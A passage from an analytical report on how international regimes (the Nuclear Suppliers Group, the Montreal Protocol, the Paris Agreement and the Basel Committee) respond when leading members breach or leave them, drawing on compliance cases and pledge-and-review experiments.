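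Imitation starts when a breach goes unanswered. The American exemption was not a breach, because every member had consented to it. Most members did consider Russia's sales a breach, and those sales showed that an exporter could stretch an exception and face criticism but no lasting penalty. China's method therefore fits imitation of Russia better than imitation of the United States, although no Chinese official appears to have cited either precedent as the reason for the sale.

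The exemption most likely made China's reactor sales to Pakistan easier without being their main cause. It gave China a political excuse and made it awkward for Washington to complain, but that awkwardness may not have mattered much. In 2001, when the United States had not yet sought an exemption and most of the group supported it, Russia still delivered the fuel. If the group had refused the American request in 2008, China might have waited longer or sold less, but Pakistan would probably have got its reactors eventually.

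### What the guidelines still prevent

All of these disputes concerned power reactors or their fuel. Members appear to have followed the guidelines more closely on enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce the material for a bomb. McGoldrick wrote in 2011 that no member had transferred such technology since the 1970s to a country that did not already have it. The exemption for India left the special restrictions on these exports in place. The group later tightened them, so members could evidently still agree on stricter rules after exempting India. The rules now require, among other things, that the buyer have an additional protocol in force.

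Exporters lose few sales through some of this restraint. McGoldrick noted that, South Korea aside, countries without the technology were not actively seeking it, so members mostly had no requests to refuse. The controls on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, probably restrict more trade. When one member refuses an export, it tells the others, and any member considering the same sale first consults the member that refused. This keeps a buyer from trying one supplier after another. The practice depends on trust, and Reitmann reports that members now share less information because several of them regard one another as rivals.

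The consensus requirement also helps to preserve the guidelines, because a member can interpret an exception broadly on its own but needs every other member's agreement to change the text. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggests that the requirement may deter attempts to weaken the guidelines, at least in the short term, even if suppliers increasingly follow their own commercial and strategic interests.

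### Changing the rule or ignoring the breach

The group changed its rule to accommodate the United States, which did more harm to the principle behind the rule than ignoring China's sales to Pakistan did. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons and accepted full inspection saw India obtain the same trade while keeping its weapons. At a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members in May 2010, several called the exemption a dangerous precedent. Because the group had ignored the Chinese sales without endorsing them, its members could still say that Pakistan did not qualify.

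But an open request gave the other members a chance to bargain. They got promises from India, inspections of more Indian facilities and a requirement that every member report approved transfers to India. The terms were public, so anyone could see which rules had changed. Members got no comparable promises in Pakistan's case. Hibbs had proposed that they ask for something in return, such as Pakistani cooperation on a treaty to stop producing weapons material or Chinese help in securing Pakistan's nuclear sites. But they had little opportunity to ask while China maintained that it didn't need permission.

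McGoldrick wanted members to press China to request an exemption and then to refuse it. This would have upheld the rule, but China had no reason to make a request it expected the group to refuse. A forum without penalties can draw a leading member into an open negotiation only if the member thinks it will probably get what it wants. The group could have offered China a fair chance of approval in exchange for real concessions, though approval would have rewarded Pakistan despite its record. An exemption on those terms would have been slightly better than silence, which let the reactor sale go ahead and left the group with no commitment to hold China to when it sold two more.

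Leniency toward the United States also brought fewer benefits than its supporters expected. A 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to heavy liability for accidents and kept foreign private companies out of India's nuclear market for years. In June 2026 the head of the American nuclear industry's trade association still hoped that a new Indian law would revive the business (ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026)).

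### India's bid to join

The United States next tried to bring India into the group. President Obama announced his support in November 2010, and in 2011 Washington circulated a paper on how to do it. One membership criterion is belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and India belongs to neither. India had applied by 2016, and Pakistan followed. Rafael Grossi, later the head of the nuclear agency, drafted conditions for admitting countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association objected that India could claim to have met them already, while Pakistan could not (Dawn).

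Supporters say that India's membership would strengthen the system. Opponents say the group would gain little by admitting India, which already follows the guidelines. India would also acquire a veto, including over any later application from Pakistan. Objectors have so far used the consensus rule to block India's admission despite American pressure, whereas in 2008 the objectors to the exemption gave way. One difference is that objectors now risk less by refusing, since India can buy most of what it wants without being a member.

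India was still seeking members' support in the summer of 2026. In June, Slovakia called its approach "constructive". In July, Australia repeated its strong support and completed arrangements for long-term uranium exports to India, under inspection and for peaceful use only (ETV Bharat's *Uranium From Australia Will Boost India's Nuclear Energy Plans* (2026)).

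## Russia and China under the ozone treaty

Russia and China both went ahead with nuclear sales that other suppliers considered improper. Each was also the source of a serious breach of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but both breaches ended. Russia stopped making CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam) in December 2000, almost five years late. In eastern China, where companies appear to have secretly made the banned gas CFC-11, emissions had fallen back to their earlier level by 2019. The other members relied mostly on talks, though they also paid Russian factories to close. These two episodes are the strongest evidence for a conciliatory response to breaches.

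The Montreal Protocol is much stronger than a non-binding forum because it is legally binding and requires members to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, points out that Russia would have lost potentially lucrative customers in developing countries if it had left.

### How the procedure works

A member that cannot meet a target despite its best efforts can report itself. Another member can submit a complaint with supporting evidence, or the treaty's secretariat can raise a problem it notices while preparing its own report. The government concerned normally has three months to reply.

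The case then goes to an Implementation Committee of ten member countries, which usually meets twice a year and tries to find out what happened and why. It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), the committee's task is to seek an "amicable solution", and a government involved in a case cannot help write the recommendations on it.

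The committee only makes recommendations, and the annual meeting of all the members decides what to do. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists the measures the meeting may take. The meeting can offer money, technology, training or help with collecting data, issue a caution, or suspend a member's rights and privileges under the treaty, including those that concern trade and funding.

### Russia asks for more time

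Russia was a leading member. It was the only producer in its region, and in 1998 it still had half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers (edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*). Like other industrialized members, it was supposed to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1 January 1996. Russia admitted that it had met the earlier targets only because output had collapsed along with the economy.

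In May 1995, Russia told the other members that it would miss the deadline. It wanted up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was beyond its control. The first argument was weak, because Russia itself had ratified the 1990 amendments that tightened the Protocol.

The Implementation Committee treated Russia's statements as a self-report, although Russia had not called them that. The two sides could not agree on monitoring or trade, so the committee sent its recommendations to the members' meeting in Vienna that December without Russia's full consent. The conditions that the meeting adopted are in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* (1995):

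- Russia had to report every year on its progress, and explain how it would carry out its phase-out plan and enforce the trade rules.
- It could export the chemicals to former Soviet republics such as Belarus and Ukraine, but had to make sure that they did not sell them on.
- If questions arose about its reports or conduct, aid would depend on settling them with the committee.

The decision only implied that Russia could not export to other industrialized countries, and it did not mention Russian sales to developing ones. Werksman calls the decision an ambiguous compromise. Several developing countries had wanted to shut Russia out of their markets altogether, partly because their own producers competed with Russian ones there. Some members therefore stood to profit from confronting a powerful offender, which members are often reluctant to do.

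Russia objected strongly, claiming that the meeting had to try aid and cautions before restricting trade, and demanded a vote. The other parties adopted the decision "by consensus" anyway and recorded Russia's dissent, a practice that Werksman calls "consensus minus one". In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a single objection would have blocked the decision. Russia reserved the right to reconsider how it applied the treaty, but by February 1996 it was telling the secretariat about new limits on its exports, including those to developing countries.

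The next meeting formally noted that Russia was in non-compliance in 1996 and, in the same decision, noted its "considerable progress" (UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25*). The members were lenient, but they still put the non-compliance on record.

### Paying factories to close

The treaty has its own fund for helping developing countries, but Russia counted as industrialized and could not draw on it. Russia owed the fund more than $54 million. Its aid came instead from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund, which released the money in stages. Before paying out the second stage, the GEF required confirmation that Russia had answered the Implementation Committee's questions satisfactorily. The GEF's support for Russian companies that used the chemicals eventually came to as much as $60 million, according to a World Bank project paper.

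The World Bank organized a separate effort to close the producers. Ten donor countries committed $19 million on top of $10 million from the GEF (edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*). In October 2000 the bank agreed to grant $26.2 million to close seven enterprises (India Environment Portal's *West pays Russia to close ozone destroying plants* (2000)). The companies received their money only after inspectors confirmed the closures, and the bank was to monitor the sites for another five years.

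Russia ended CFC production on 20 December 2000. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* notes that Russia had missed its interim targets for both 1999 and 2000. Russia had asked for a five-year extension in 1995, which the other members never granted, but it took almost exactly five extra years. Because the other members tolerated the delay without changing the rule, no other country could use Russia's case to claim a later deadline.

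The effect of the money is harder to judge. The World Bank reports that Russian production of all ozone-depleting chemicals had already dropped from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 12,000 in 1998. The seven enterprises could make roughly 140,000 tonnes a year (edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*), so they were running at less than a tenth of capacity. In 1995 the treaty's technical experts had suggested that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out because many companies would go bankrupt, though thousands of jobs would be lost. The head of the expert group expected a delay of up to four years without aid, but the actual delay, with aid, was nearly five years.

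Still, idle factories can restart, and Russia's economy was bound to recover. Trade controls also failed to stop smuggling. Werksman cites an estimate that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 matched the amount that the EU could legally make that year. The donors paid less than $200 per tonne of annual capacity to remove the possibility that Russia would become a large producer again. That was probably a good bargain even if the slump had caused most of the fall in production until then.

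### A gas that disappeared too slowly

Russia announced its breach in advance. In the Chinese case, the first evidence came from air samples.

By 2010, all members were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to blow insulating foam. Old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of it in 2008. Scientists expected this store, known as a bank, to leak more slowly each year as it emptied. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had instead risen after 2012.

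Scientists can estimate emissions of CFC-11 from how quickly its concentration in the atmosphere changes. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys the gas, and an average molecule lasts roughly 57.5 years. If nobody emitted any, the concentration would fall by about 1.7 percent a year. It fell by 0.85 percent a year from 2002 to 2012, and by only 0.4 percent a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. New emissions must have made up the difference, unless the atmosphere had begun to destroy the gas more slowly.

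Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000. In their more detailed models, changes in upper-atmosphere circulation could account for up to half of that increase. The gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened by 50%. Air takes time to mix across the equator, so this pointed to a growing source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial chemicals that blow in from eastern Asia in autumn.

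Faster leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, since the share of stored CFC-11 escaping each year would have had to double in fifteen years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

### Tracing the emissions to eastern China

Global averages cannot show which country emitted a gas, so scientists also need frequent measurements close to the source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When polluted air passes a station, the concentration of CFC-11 jumps above its background level. A computer model uses weather records to trace where that air had been over the preceding days. Researchers need many of these jumps, with winds from different directions, to estimate which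 pattern of emissions best fits all the readings.

Emissions from eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, members of the team wrote in Dialogue Earth. That increase was roughly half of the global rise.

Two papers published in February 2021 covered developments through 2019, one worldwide and the other in eastern China. A factsheet by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2021) presents their results side by side.

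| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure similar in 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |
| Rise from the first period to the second | 13 ± 7 | 7 ± 4 |
| Fall from the second period to 2019 | 17 ± 7 | 10 ± 3 |

The world totals are uncertain by 10,000 tonnes in every period, nearly as much as the rise. The changes are somewhat better known than the totals, probably because an error in the assumed lifetime of the gas would push every year's figure in the same direction. Eastern China accounted for 60 percent of the global fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points.

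Emissions of two other chemicals supported the conclusion that factories had been making CFC-11. Producers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually make CFC-12 alongside it. Emissions of both carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China rose and fell in a similar way to CFC-11 emissions.

### What China admitted and disputed

Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a nonprofit, identified likely users of banned CFCs by posing as buyers. Eighteen factories in ten Chinese provinces admitted using the chemicals, according to The Express Tribune's *Report accuses China factories over ozone-depleting gas*. Traders said that most Chinese makers of this foam used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the alternatives. Laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples.

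China's government acknowledged some illegal production but not on that scale. At a meeting of a treaty working group, Chinese representatives told the agency that they were following up on its findings but could not confirm its calculations (Dialogue Earth). China's embassy in London wrote that officials had investigated 19 foam manufacturers and found one using CFC-11, and that six investigations were still open. When Rigby and colleagues published their results, the environment ministry disputed them but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties (HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*).

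The official record for 2010 to 2018 lists 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production, in which the authorities destroyed about 84 tonnes of the gas. Special inspections in 2018 closed two more production sites, in Liaoning and Henan, and seized 29.9 tonnes (Cooling Post). China Daily reported that the ministry also checked 1,172 companies in the second half of that year. According to a paper that the UNEP Ozone Secretariat circulated for the 2019 meeting, by September 2019 the ministry had trained 370 local officers to carry out inspections and use portable detectors, and ten chemical producers had set up a hotline and a reward fund for informers.

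The seizures add up to at most 114 tonnes, less than 2 percent of the extra gas that eastern China was emitting in a single year. A factory may have sold thousands of tonnes before it was raided, but the cases China disclosed still do not come close to explaining what the stations measured. Either the authorities shut down far more production than they announced, or the crackdown frightened most producers into stopping before anyone caught them.

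### No finding against China

The Montreal Protocol's members never formally found China in non-compliance over CFC-11. China did not report itself, and no other government appears to have filed a complaint. At their November 2018 meeting in Quito, the members asked expert panels to study "unexpected emissions" of CFC-11, without naming a country. In June, the UN's environment program had said that illegal production demanded decisive action, while describing its own "close collaboration with China" (UNEP (2018)).

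A member that doesn't report its own violation may escape a formal record, because the procedure depends largely on figures that governments submit. Those figures leave out illegal factories, and the committee cannot send inspectors without an invitation. Members that do report a violation get a formal record. In 2025, for example, Israel reported exceeding its limit for a related group of chemicals by a few tonnes, weighted for their effect on ozone. The committee listed the case as non-compliance and asked for a plan of action (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), although the excess was thousands of times smaller than the emissions from eastern China.

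Discretion was practical because it let China police its factories without first conceding that it had broken the treaty, much as the superpowers in the 1970s stopped disputed military practices while insisting that they were legal. A formal case might have turned an argument about chemical companies into one about national honor, but it might also have revealed who made the gas, how much they made and where it went. The Environmental Investigation Agency complained in *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* that the enforcement system was "not fit-for-purpose".

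### What ended the breaches

Independent air measurements were indispensable in China's case, because without them the official figures would still show that production had ended on time. Publicity also seems to have prompted the crackdown. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reaches that conclusion, and global emissions did not drop sharply until 2019, the year after the first paper. But the chemical evidence suggests that production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018, so some factories may have stopped before the scientists published anything.

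Cheap substitutes, often credited for the ozone treaty's success, explain little of what happened in Russia and China. Russia could not make the main substitutes itself, and importing them was expensive. Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 because it cost less. But substitutes did exist, so compliance raised costs without depriving anyone of refrigerators or insulation.

In Russia's case, money probably mattered more than the trade limits. Werksman expected the GEF's grants to outweigh the loosely worded restrictions, and he describes conditional aid as a powerful backstop to a fragile system. The managerial account is right that Russia lacked the means to comply. But the response was much firmer than talk and assistance, since it included annual reporting, export limits, a formal finding and payment only after closure. The ban on trade with countries outside the treaty also made leaving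 unattractive for Russia.

Nobody threatened China with trade restrictions, at least not publicly. But the illegal producers were small, and their profits meant little to the state. Once scientists had exposed them, the embarrassment of protecting them would have outweighed the money lost by closing them. Gentle treatment was unusually likely to work because the Chinese government cared far less about cheap foam than the Soviet military did about its radar at Krasnoyarsk or Assad did about his chemical weapons.

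### What is still in the foam

The observed emissions are only part of what the factories made, because most CFC-11 stays in the foam at first and seeps out over decades. NOAA estimates that unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's banks of stored CFC-11. The upper figure is about half of what the banks held in 2008. The estimate for eastern China alone is 75,000 tonnes, with a range of 46,000 to 112,000.

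Scientists have not located the source of the remaining emissions. The monitoring network has large gaps, and the stations in South Korea and Japan mainly detect emissions from eastern China, so the rest could have come from elsewhere in China or from another country. Global emissions in 2019 may still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what they would have been if everyone had stopped production on time. Some of that excess is gas escaping from the illegally made foam, and the measurements could not rule out that some came from continued production.

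The damage to the ozone layer should be small if the decline lasts. NOAA expects the episode to increase atmospheric chlorine from long-lived gases by less than 2.5 percent.

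## The Paris climate agreement after American withdrawal, and experiments on pledges

The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in December 2015, lets each member choose its own target, whereas the ozone treaty set deadlines and paid some members to comply. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Researchers have tested parts of its design on students and voters, which nobody has done for most of the agreements discussed so far.

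### Pledge and review

Under pledge and review, each member sets its own target and the others examine its progress. Each government in the Paris Agreement submits an emissions target every five years, reports on what it has done, and answers questions from experts and other governments. The members also assess their collective progress every five years. The United Nations' *ClimateChange* page says the agreement commits all major emitters to cut their pollution and strengthen their commitments over time.

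The Paris agreement is a treaty, but only parts of it are binding. Members must submit targets, pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them, and report the results. Each government sets its own target and is not obliged to meet it. Rich countries must help poorer ones financially, but the treaty does not set how much each owes.

Article 15 of the agreement creates a committee to promote compliance and requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can establish that a government failed to submit a target or a report, but it cannot rule that a target was too weak. Paris therefore works much like a non-binding forum on how large emission cuts should be and whether governments achieve them, and its committee fits the managerial account almost exactly.

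### Two American exits

The United States is a leading member of the Paris agreement because it is the second-largest emitter today and has produced nearly a quarter of the carbon dioxide that countries have emitted since 1850. President Trump announced in 2017 that it would leave, but no member could give notice in the agreement's first three years, and notice takes a year to take effect. Gazeta's *EUA dizem à ONU que estão deixando formalmente o Acordo de Paris* reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the UN on 4 November 2019. The United States left on 4 November 2020, and President Biden brought it back on 19 February 2021.

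Trump began a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also began to withdraw from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the agreement rests. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains that this was the bigger step because a future president who wanted to return might need a new Senate vote. Presidents Obama and Biden had relied on the Senate's unanimous ratification of the convention to take part in the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate again.

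The United States left the Paris agreement by the treaty's own procedure, so it did not breach the treaty. Its refusal to sign an AI summit statement was not a breach either. But the Paris withdrawal was still a defection, because the United States dropped Biden's promise to cut American emissions by 61 to 66 percent by 2035.

### How the other members responded

Other governments publicly regretted the decision and said they would carry on. The European climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called the American move to leave the convention "regrettable and unfortunate", according to Vasilopoulos in *United States Moves to Withdraw from UN Climate Treaty*. China, the European Union and Canada co-hosted a meeting in Brussels in June 2026. China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said there that the process would not stop or slow down because some countries stayed away, the Thai news agency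 InfoQuest reported. Neither official threatened the United States with consequences.

The record on targets is mixed. No other country left the agreement during the first American withdrawal. In late 2020 the European Union raised its 2030 target from a 40 percent cut in emissions to at least 55 percent, and China promised to become carbon neutral by 2060. After Trump's return, China announced its first target to cut emissions outright, by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, which many analysts considered modest. In November 2026 governments debated a text stating that the world would still warm by about 2.6°C even if every current national plan were carried out, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*.

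American funding is harder to replace than American statements of support. The United States paid about $2 billion over a decade into the Green Climate Fund, which supports poorer countries, before leaving it in January 2026. At the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, members promised to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that a year later they could not agree on a baseline. Until they do, nobody can say how much money tripling would require or which donor has fallen short.

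That later conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political agreement, the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. The United States sent no delegation, but its absence does not seem to explain the failure well. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed text because it was too weak. The text did not mention fossil fuels, which members had agreed to move away from in 2023. Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* reports that the main opponents of naming them were Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia.

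Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the Europeans, who threatened to walk out. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. On either account, the governments that blocked the text wanted a stronger one, which is the opposite of imitating the United States. An American delegation sent by Trump is very unlikely to have helped them get stronger wording on fossil fuels.

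### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

Global emissions have kept rising under the Paris Agreement, including while the United States was a member. They fell sharply in 2020, the year of the first US exit, because of the pandemic. A simple comparison of emissions before and after that exit could therefore wrongly suggest that it reduced them.

The summits are no easier to interpret. The United States attended the Copenhagen conference, which failed, and skipped the one in Brazil, which reached an agreement. By the time of the Antalya meeting, governments were also dealing with a war in Iran and an oil price shock. Governments prepare new targets over several years and respond to elections, energy prices and cheaper solar panels as well as to American policy, so the targets are hard to interpret too. China might have promised a deeper cut if the United States had stayed, but no one can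 tell from the target it actually set.

To measure the effect of the American exit convincingly, researchers would need to know what governments would have done without it. They cannot observe this, so some have run experiments in which they decide who faces a review or hears about a broken promise. These experiments allow a fair comparison but leave out most of the politics.

### A climate game with poker chips

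Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, divided 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 39 groups of five. Each student received five black chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. The black chips stood for cheap ways to cut emissions and the red chips for expensive ways, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, though the instructions did not mention the climate.

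Each contributed chip paid five cents to every player. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily and reached zero at 100. The five players had only 25 cheap black chips between them, so they could not reduce that chance without contributing expensive ones too.

Once a group had passed 50 chips, each additional red chip lowered the risk of losing €20 by two percentage points, which was worth 40 cents to each player. With the five-cent payment, the contributor got back 45 cents for each euro, while the group as a whole gained €2.25. Each player would finish with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed anything. These totals include €19 that each player had at the start and could not contribute.

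The students first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal was adopted. They then pledged individual contributions and contributed in two rounds. They could see everyone's figures throughout, and nobody had to keep a pledge. Some groups played only this game. In the others, students also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

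Grading had its clearest effect on the targets. Students who received no grades proposed an average of about 79 chips, and those graded after the pledges or at the end proposed about 13 more. Pledges also rose in all three kinds of graded groups, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Contributions increased much less reliably. Grading after the pledges or between the rounds had no statistically significant effect on them. When grading came at the end, contributions were 19 percent higher than without it, and the average chance of catastrophe was 62 percent, compared with 84 percent without grading. That improvement would be valuable, but it falls just short of the usual standards of significance (p = 0.112). With about ten groups of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

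Barrett and Dannenberg find that review worked indirectly. Higher targets led to higher pledges, which led players to expect more from one another, and players who expected more gave more. But high pledges did not reliably predict high contributions. Students who promised little almost always gave little, and so did some who promised a lot. Among players who contributed the same amount, graders gave worse marks at the end of the game to those who had pledged more, so a government that expected this kind of review might reasonably promise less.

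The experiment also offers some evidence that players imitated low contributors. Eleven groups contributed at least 75 chips, and together they included only one player who had given five chips or fewer in the first round. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer together included about ten such players. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, other players reduced their contributions in the second round after seeing that someone had given so little. Part of the difference arises because a player who gives little also lowers the group's total directly.

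A later laboratory experiment on a bargaining version of pledge and review had more encouraging results. The procedure made groups more efficient in every setting tested, perhaps because willing cooperators could test their partners without risk. The experiment used a different game, so it does not disprove the first result.

### Whether voters want to retaliate

In the repeated game described earlier, members keep their promises because they fear that the others will stop cooperating. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, looked for public support for that threat in polls from 26 countries. In one set, covering the United States and twelve European countries with roughly 1,000 people in each, an average of 79 percent wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less. In another, covering sixteen countries, an average of 86 percent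 wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement, while 8 percent wanted it to act only if the others did.

They also asked 708 American adults, recruited online, how the United States should respond to changes in other countries' use of fossil fuels. When other countries reduced their use, some respondents wanted America to do more. When other countries increased it, average support for American restraint did not fall. A few people wanted America to relax its efforts, but about as many wanted it to compensate by doing more.

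The same 708 people then considered a country that had said it would use less fossil fuel but had greatly increased its use. For about half of them, the country had promised the reduction in a treaty. Each person could choose more than one response.

| What the United States should do | Promise without a treaty | Promise in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Use more fossil fuels itself | 3% | 2% |
| Criticize the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
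| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |
| Take no action | 19% | 11% |

The treaty raised support for public criticism by 11 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 19) and for ending trade by 14 points (7 to 21). This suggests that an informal promise is weaker politically as well as legally, because people are less willing to punish a country that breaks it. The sample was unusually liberal, with twice as many Democrats as Republicans, and the question left out the cost of ending trade, so support might shrink once prices rose.

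Low support for retaliating in kind means voters are unlikely to demand that their government abandon its climate policy because the United States has left. This makes other governments less likely to follow the American example. But it also gives a leading member little reason to fear that the others will stop their efforts, so it can leave and still benefit from them.

In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) found similar results from three experiments in ten major emitting countries. The public mostly supported climate action regardless of what others did. In most of the countries, people favored making part of their country's pledge conditional only if their government also made a substantial unconditional commitment.

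### Criticism from abroad

Foreign governments can criticize a country without weakening their own climate policies. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz tested how Americans would react to such criticism. In 2018 they asked 2,884 adults to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent. Some read that the country then passed no new laws, and others read that it passed laws to cut emissions by 5 or 25 percent. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself. The table gives the share who approved of their government's actions.

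| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, the government gained only nine points by keeping its whole promise instead of a fifth of it. When foreigners criticized it only for falling short, the gain was about 30 points. Criticism therefore mattered most when a government had kept part of its promise and hoped for full credit. This is encouraging for forums that face partial disclosure or half-kept promises, if someone can show how much is missing.

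A government can reduce the loss of approval by how it responds. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the government apologized and promised to do more, and the loss of approval for the 5 percent cut shrank from 22 points to eight. In a third, with 1,214 people, it told other countries to stop meddling, and the loss was still 16 points. An apology is easy to make, but the experiment did not follow people long enough to see whether they would accept a second apology.

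The main result held up when the researchers repeated that part of the study in January 2021, as one condition in a new experiment with 2,878 people. Criticism from many countries reduced approval by 19 points, close to the 22 points found earlier. It made no clear difference whether the critics were American allies.

These experiments are less informative about withdrawal. A government that leaves the agreement and does nothing resembles the government in the experiments that passed no laws. Foreign criticism barely affected that government's approval because few people approved of it anyway. Only 17 percent of Americans in the survey supported doing nothing, yet American voters re-elected a president who had already withdrawn the country from the Paris Agreement once. Voters choose presidents for many reasons, so a candidate can win despite an unpopular policy.

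Leaving may also weaken support for climate policy at home. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports survey experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of emission controls if their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its targets are voluntary.

### From students and voters to governments and companies

In the poker-chip game, review made students promise more but did not reliably make them give more. Nothing about governments suggests that they find it harder to inflate promises. A forum that counts new pledges as progress may therefore overstate its success, because review can raise pledges more easily than it changes what members do.

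The game is a poor model of a leading member. All five students had the same number of chips and faced the same loss. None could leave, and all of them could see what the others had given. A real leading member may expect to suffer less than the others from the shared danger, and it can leave before anyone grades it. Its absence matters more than one student's refusal. Even in the game, if one student gave nothing and the other four gave everything, the group would still face a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. That chance would be higher if the student who gave nothing held more than a fifth of the chips.

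The stakes in the experiment also differ from those in real negotiations. Students risked €20 and a bad grade from strangers who knew them only by a letter. Governments deal with one another for decades, so criticism might affect them more, but cutting emissions also costs them far more than a few euros. It is unclear which difference matters more. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend keeping pledge and review but adding trade measures, joint work on technology, or separate agreements on particular gases, such as a planned amendment to the ozone treaty to cover a family of refrigerants. The treaty's members adopted that amendment later in 2016.

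Trade measures would give a review some force, but governments disagree about whether they are legitimate. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes research finding that rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were most likely to consider such measures legitimate and useful. Other countries were more likely to see them as a threat to cooperation.

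A company's customers, employees and investors may react to criticism much as voters do. Tingley and Tomz cite earlier research showing that companies earn goodwill with partial environmental measures, and that criticism from campaign groups can reduce that goodwill. Criticism is therefore most likely to work against a company that publishes a safety policy and follows only part of it. It may have little effect on a company that never promised anything, or on one that has openly dropped a promise and whose customers do not mind.

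## The Basel bank capital rules after American delay

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how well banks must protect themselves against losses. It publicly grades its members on how faithfully they have adopted those standards, unlike the students in the climate game, who graded one another privately. KNF's *International organizations*, a guide from Poland's financial supervisor, lists 45 members, all central banks and bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. In its charter, the Basel Committee (2018) states that its decisions "do not have legal force". It decides by consensus, and members commit to putting each standard into their own law by an agreed date.

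An international body that set AI safety standards would probably look much like the Basel Committee, where officials without international authority write rules for private firms that compete across borders. A failure in one country can damage others, but a government that applies the rules early imposes costs on its own firms that foreign rivals avoid.

### What the final rules changed

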